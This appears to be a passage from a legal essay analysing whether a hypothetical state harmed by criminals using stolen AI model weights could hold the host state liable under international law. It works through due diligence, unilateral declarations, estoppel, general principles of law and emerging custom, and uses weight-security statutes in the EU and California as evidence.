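B has hardly any evidence that legislators passed weight-security laws out of a sense of obligation to other states, so it can't prove the new rule. It can still use the laws in arguments that don't depend on opinio juris. A court could consult them to decide what an existing duty requires, or rely on one against the state that passed it. Lawyers could compare them in search of a general principle of law, which is a separate source of international law. Governments could also build on them to create a custom later. In B's dispute with A, the argument from an existing duty is by far the most useful.

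### Working out what an existing duty requires

The legal basis for this argument is the duty to prevent harm. The statutes can help B prove that A could foresee a serious risk and failed to take a reasonable measure against it. They don't help B prove the rest of the claim, that the duty covers harm done with stolen weights, because a law on how companies store their files doesn't show how far an international duty extends.

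To prove foresight, B can cite what other governments published before the theft. The EU's legislators listed model theft among the dangers in the AI Act, and Californian committee staff warned that attackers could use AI against power grids. A hosts a frontier developer, so it can hardly say that nobody could have known. These texts show only that officials were worried, and legislators sometimes worry about remote dangers. But the law of the sea tribunal required only "plausible indications of potential risks", which published warnings from several governments might well provide.

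B needs far fewer states to prove that a measure was reasonable than to prove custom, since one government's working rule can show that such a rule is feasible. An American appeal court reasoned similarly in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case about two tugs that lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Only one line on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, but the court still found the two tugs unseaworthy because a reliable set was cheap.

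International judges have also used foreign standards. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice compared the Uruguayan mill's technology with a European Commission document on the best available techniques for making paper. Neither Argentina nor Uruguay belongs to the EU, though both had cited European standards in their arguments.

B cites European law only to show what a government could have done, so A's objection that foreign law doesn't bind it is true but doesn't answer B's argument. A has a more serious objection to California's SB 53, which sets no level of security and so can't show what level A should have required. At most, SB 53 shows that A could have made its company publish a security plan, and B would then have to explain how a published plan would have stopped the thieves. The European code, though voluntary, is better evidence because it lists actual measures.

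A may also say that B is passing off a new rule as an interpretation of an old one. William Thomas Worster, in a chapter of *Methods of CIL Interpretation in International Courts* (Fortuna, Gorobets and colleagues, 2024), notes that lawyers usually prove a customary rule's existence and content together, although they are distinct. A Swiss court separated them when it considered whether a member of Algeria's collective presidency had a head of state's immunity. It accepted that heads of state have immunity and reasoned from the purpose of that immunity, without surveying state practice. But when the International Court of Justice inferred a foreign minister's immunity from the functions of the office, Judge Van den Wyngaert called this "a mere analogy" with diplomats and heads of state.

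Like the Swiss court, B can safely argue about how closely A had to supervise its company. Its claim that the duty covers stolen software at all is more open to Van den Wyngaert's criticism.

### Holding a law against the state that passed it

Suppose the thieves had instead robbed a company in state F, which has copied SB 53. The company published a plan to encrypt its weights but never encrypted them, and F's officials never checked. B could cite F's statute to show that F knew about the danger and had the power to act when the company failed to follow its plan.

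B would still need the duty to prevent harm as its legal basis, because a state that breaks its own law doesn't automatically break international law. In the *ELSI* case of 1989, the mayor of Palermo had requisitioned an American-owned factory, and Italian authorities later found the requisition unlawful under Italian law. The International Court of Justice held that this alone did not make the requisition arbitrary under Italy's treaty with the United States.

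The American reversals hurt B's argument much less here than they hurt its argument for custom, because a repealed law is still good evidence of what officials knew when they wrote it. The federal government has revoked its 2023 reporting order, but it can't plausibly claim that it no longer knows about the danger or that it has no way of asking companies about it.

The main objection is that this penalises governments for legislating. F would be worse off than A, which did nothing, and other states might respond by passing vaguer laws. This concern is fair, but it is much weaker if a court also asks what a state should have known, because A then gains little from its inaction. A court should also remember Cockburn's point that a state may set itself a stricter standard than international law requires. F's failure to enforce its statute is evidence that it could have done more, but F may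 still have met its international duty.

### Whether a statute can be a binding promise

A state can bind itself to other states by making a public declaration, even without a treaty, if it intends to be bound. The International Court of Justice held this in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974). No other state has to accept the promise or give anything in return. While Australia and New Zealand were suing France over its nuclear tests, the French president and several ministers announced that France would stop testing in the atmosphere after the 1974 series. The court found that France had addressed the whole world and had to expect other states to rely on what it said.

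The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) sets out when a declaration binds the state that makes it. A state must make the declaration publicly and show a will to be bound. The speaker must have authority to commit the state, as presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers do. The terms must be clear and specific, and a court should read them narrowly if their scope is in doubt. The state can't revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Other states take on obligations under the declaration only if they clearly accept them.

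An ordinary weight-security law doesn't meet these conditions. Legislators write it to regulate companies and expect to be able to amend it, as New York's did before their law took effect. California's governor also has no general authority to make promises to foreign countries for the United States. While the Commission was working on the principles, a United Nations report recorded the concern that states want to make statements "without feeling constrained by the possibility of having to accept legal commitments".

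Judges have been cautious about treating even a president's public statement as legally binding. In 1975, during a border dispute with its neighbour, now called Burkina Faso, Mali's president told a news agency that his government would accept an African mediation commission's decision even if the border ran through Bamako, Mali's capital. A chamber of the International Court of Justice decided in 1986 that this statement did not bind Mali. The two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted the commission's decision to be binding.

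A statute can become part of an international commitment if the government presents it to other states as a commitment. Austria's parliament passed a constitutional law in October 1955 declaring the country permanently neutral, and the government then notified other states and asked them to recognise its neutrality. Lawyers still disagree about whether Austria's duty came from its own declaration or from the other states' recognition. A government could do the same with a law on securing AI model weights, but none appears to have done so.

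Estoppel might also bind F. It stops a state from going back on a clear position that another state has relied on to its detriment. The International Law Commission's rapporteur discussed estoppel in 2004, as part of the same project on unilateral acts. B would have to show, for example, that it put off strengthening its power grid because F had assured it that F's developers were secure. Neither doctrine helps B against A, which has passed no law and made no promises.

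### General principles of law

The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists general principles of law separately from treaties and custom. Unlike custom, general principles do not require opinio juris, the belief that international law requires the conduct. A legislature that regulated AI companies purely to protect local jobs could therefore still have contributed to a principle that national legal systems share.

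The Commission has completed its own work on the subject. Oyarzábal presented the final draft in his *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* (2025). The Commission adopted the text of its 12 conclusions on 27 April 2026 and the commentaries in late July (International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026)). The General Assembly's legal committee was due to begin debating the Commission's reports on 26 October (UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026)). Like the ILC Conclusions on custom, the new text is guidance and doesn't bind states.

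Under the International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025), B must meet two requirements to prove a principle that comes from national law. It must compare national laws and court decisions widely enough across the regions of the world to show that the principle is common to "the various legal systems". It must then show that the principle is compatible with the international legal system and so can be transposed, or carried over, to it.

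A comparison of national laws does not support a principle that developers must secure their model weights. The EU requires security and three American states require disclosure, which is far from a wide and representative sample. ReliefWeb reports that a UN working group on business and human rights found AI legislation in general to be fragmented, lacking both universal standards and the perspective of the Global South.

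B could look for a broader principle, such as a duty on anyone who keeps a dangerous thing to take reasonable care that nobody steals it. Stolen cars are a rough test of whether legal systems share one. German law holds a car's owner liable for a thief's accident if the owner's fault made the theft possible. But in 1993 an English court held that a bus company was not liable when a thief took an unlocked minibus with its key in the ignition and killed a cyclist. France's highest court ruled in 1941 that the owner of a stolen car was no longer its keeper, and so was not strictly liable for the death the thief caused. Three countries are a small sample, but if legal systems disagree about stolen cars, they are unlikely to share a settled principle on stolen software.

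Most legal systems probably share the even broader idea that people must take reasonable care not to injure others. Oyarzábal traces due diligence to ideas of fault and negligence in the common law, so principles of private law have influenced the duties of states before. But a general principle of reasonable care would add little for B, since the customary duty to prevent harm already requires such care. Under the Commission's conclusions, courts mainly turn to general principles when other rules leave an issue unresolved.

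Transposition is also harder for B than the word "compatible" suggests. The national laws require a company to protect its files or publish a plan. B would have to turn this into a duty that A owes to B, which changes who has the duty and who can claim under it. Portugal tried something similar in *Right of Passage*. It compared the national laws that let the owner of a landlocked plot cross a neighbour's land, and argued that a state with an enclave had a similar right. The International Court of Justice decided the case on local practice and did not rule on the argument. Courts have been more willing to borrow national rules about how to conduct a trial. In *Corfu Channel*, the court accepted indirect evidence partly because every legal system admits it.

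The Commission also recognises principles that form within the international system, if the community of nations accepts them as "intrinsic" to that system. National statutes are poor evidence of that acceptance. B would need to show how states treat each other, which requires much the same evidence as proving custom.

### The start of a future custom

For weight-security laws to become part of a future custom, enough governments would have to start describing their laws to other states as something states owe one another. Parliaments would not have to pass the laws again. The invented example below shows how small the difference in wording can be.

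| Occasion | Evidence of acceptance as law | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A minister introduces a bill | "International law obliges us to make developers protect weights whose theft could injure other states." | "We must protect our developers from foreign rivals." |
| A government publishes its legal adviser's opinion | "A state that leaves its developers unsupervised breaches a duty to its neighbours." | "Supervision would be good policy." |
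| A UN debate | "Every state is already bound to require this." | "We encourage every state to consider this." |
| A government sends the International Law Commission examples of its practice | "We passed this act to meet our duty of due diligence." | A copy of the act, without comment |
| A government writes to another after a theft | "You broke international law, and we claim compensation." | "Please help us investigate." |

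Current statements mostly belong in the right-hand column. One of the British principles on CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence* page is that AI should be "secure", but Britain presents the principles as its vision for the technology and doesn't say that international law requires them. The UN's human rights office has gone further in one respect by saying that states should use due diligence to prevent human rights risks from AI, in a report summarised in CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. The office isn't a state, so its view is not opinio juris, though governments' replies could be.

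Governments could easily use the Commission's project on due diligence to explain their weight-security laws. The Commission's members debated Ridings's first report in the summer of 2026, and Oyarzábal urged them to study different regions more closely. He thought this could produce a useful registry of legislation even if no general rule emerges. A government that listed its law there as a way of meeting an international duty would give the explanation that its legislators left out.

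Governments also have a reason to avoid such statements, because another state could quote them in a claim for compensation. That reason is strongest for the states that host frontier developers. Even many new statements would come too late to help B, since A can only have broken a rule that bound it at the time.

### B's claim against A

Suppose first that B relies on a customary rule specifically about model weights. Its claim would run:

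1. Custom obliges every state to make frontier developers on its territory take reasonable measures to secure their weights.
2. A hosted a frontier developer and did nothing to make it secure its weights.
3. A therefore broke the rule.
4. Proper measures would have prevented the theft, and with it the blackout.
5. A must compensate B.

Here B has to use the statutes to establish the rule itself, and it lacks the opinio juris to do so. If a court accepted the rule anyway, the rest of B's case would be fairly easy to make. The European texts would help define "reasonable measures", and B would not have to prove that A had reason to worry about this particular company, because the rule would require every state with a frontier developer to take precautions.

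With only the general duty to prevent harm, B has to write a longer claim:

1. Custom obliges A to exercise due diligence so that activities under its jurisdiction do not seriously harm other states.
2. This duty covers harm that criminals do with weights stolen from a company in A.
3. A knew, or should have known, that such a theft was a serious risk.
4. A could reasonably have reduced the risk and did not.
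5. Proper measures would have prevented the theft, and with it the blackout.
6. A must compensate B.

The statutes do not help establish the first two steps, and the claim may well fail at the second. The statutes are good evidence of what A should have known and fairly good evidence of what it could have done. But if A chose another method, such as tests by its security service, its lack of a statute proves little.

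A might add that it left its own citizens just as exposed, but investment law offers only a weak comparison for this argument. Oyarzábal recalls that Latin American and Caribbean states have resisted, in that field, any standard of diligence that protects foreigners better than nationals. But a foreign investor chooses to do business in the country, whereas the people who lost their electricity live in B and had no say in how A regulated its companies.

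Compensation under both versions of the claim also depends on causation. In its 2007 judgment on Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice found Serbia in breach of its duty to prevent genocide without requiring proof that Serbia could have stopped the killing. But it refused compensation because nobody had shown with enough certainty that action by Serbia would have averted the genocide. B could likewise win a ruling that A broke its duty and still receive no money.

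The European code could help B with causation if its measures address the kind of theft that occurred. Suppose the thieves spent three days copying the weights to a machine the company did not manage. The code's measures include an alert for this kind of copying, so B could argue that a similar requirement in A would have given the company time to cut the connection. SB 53 would help much less because it does not require such an alert.
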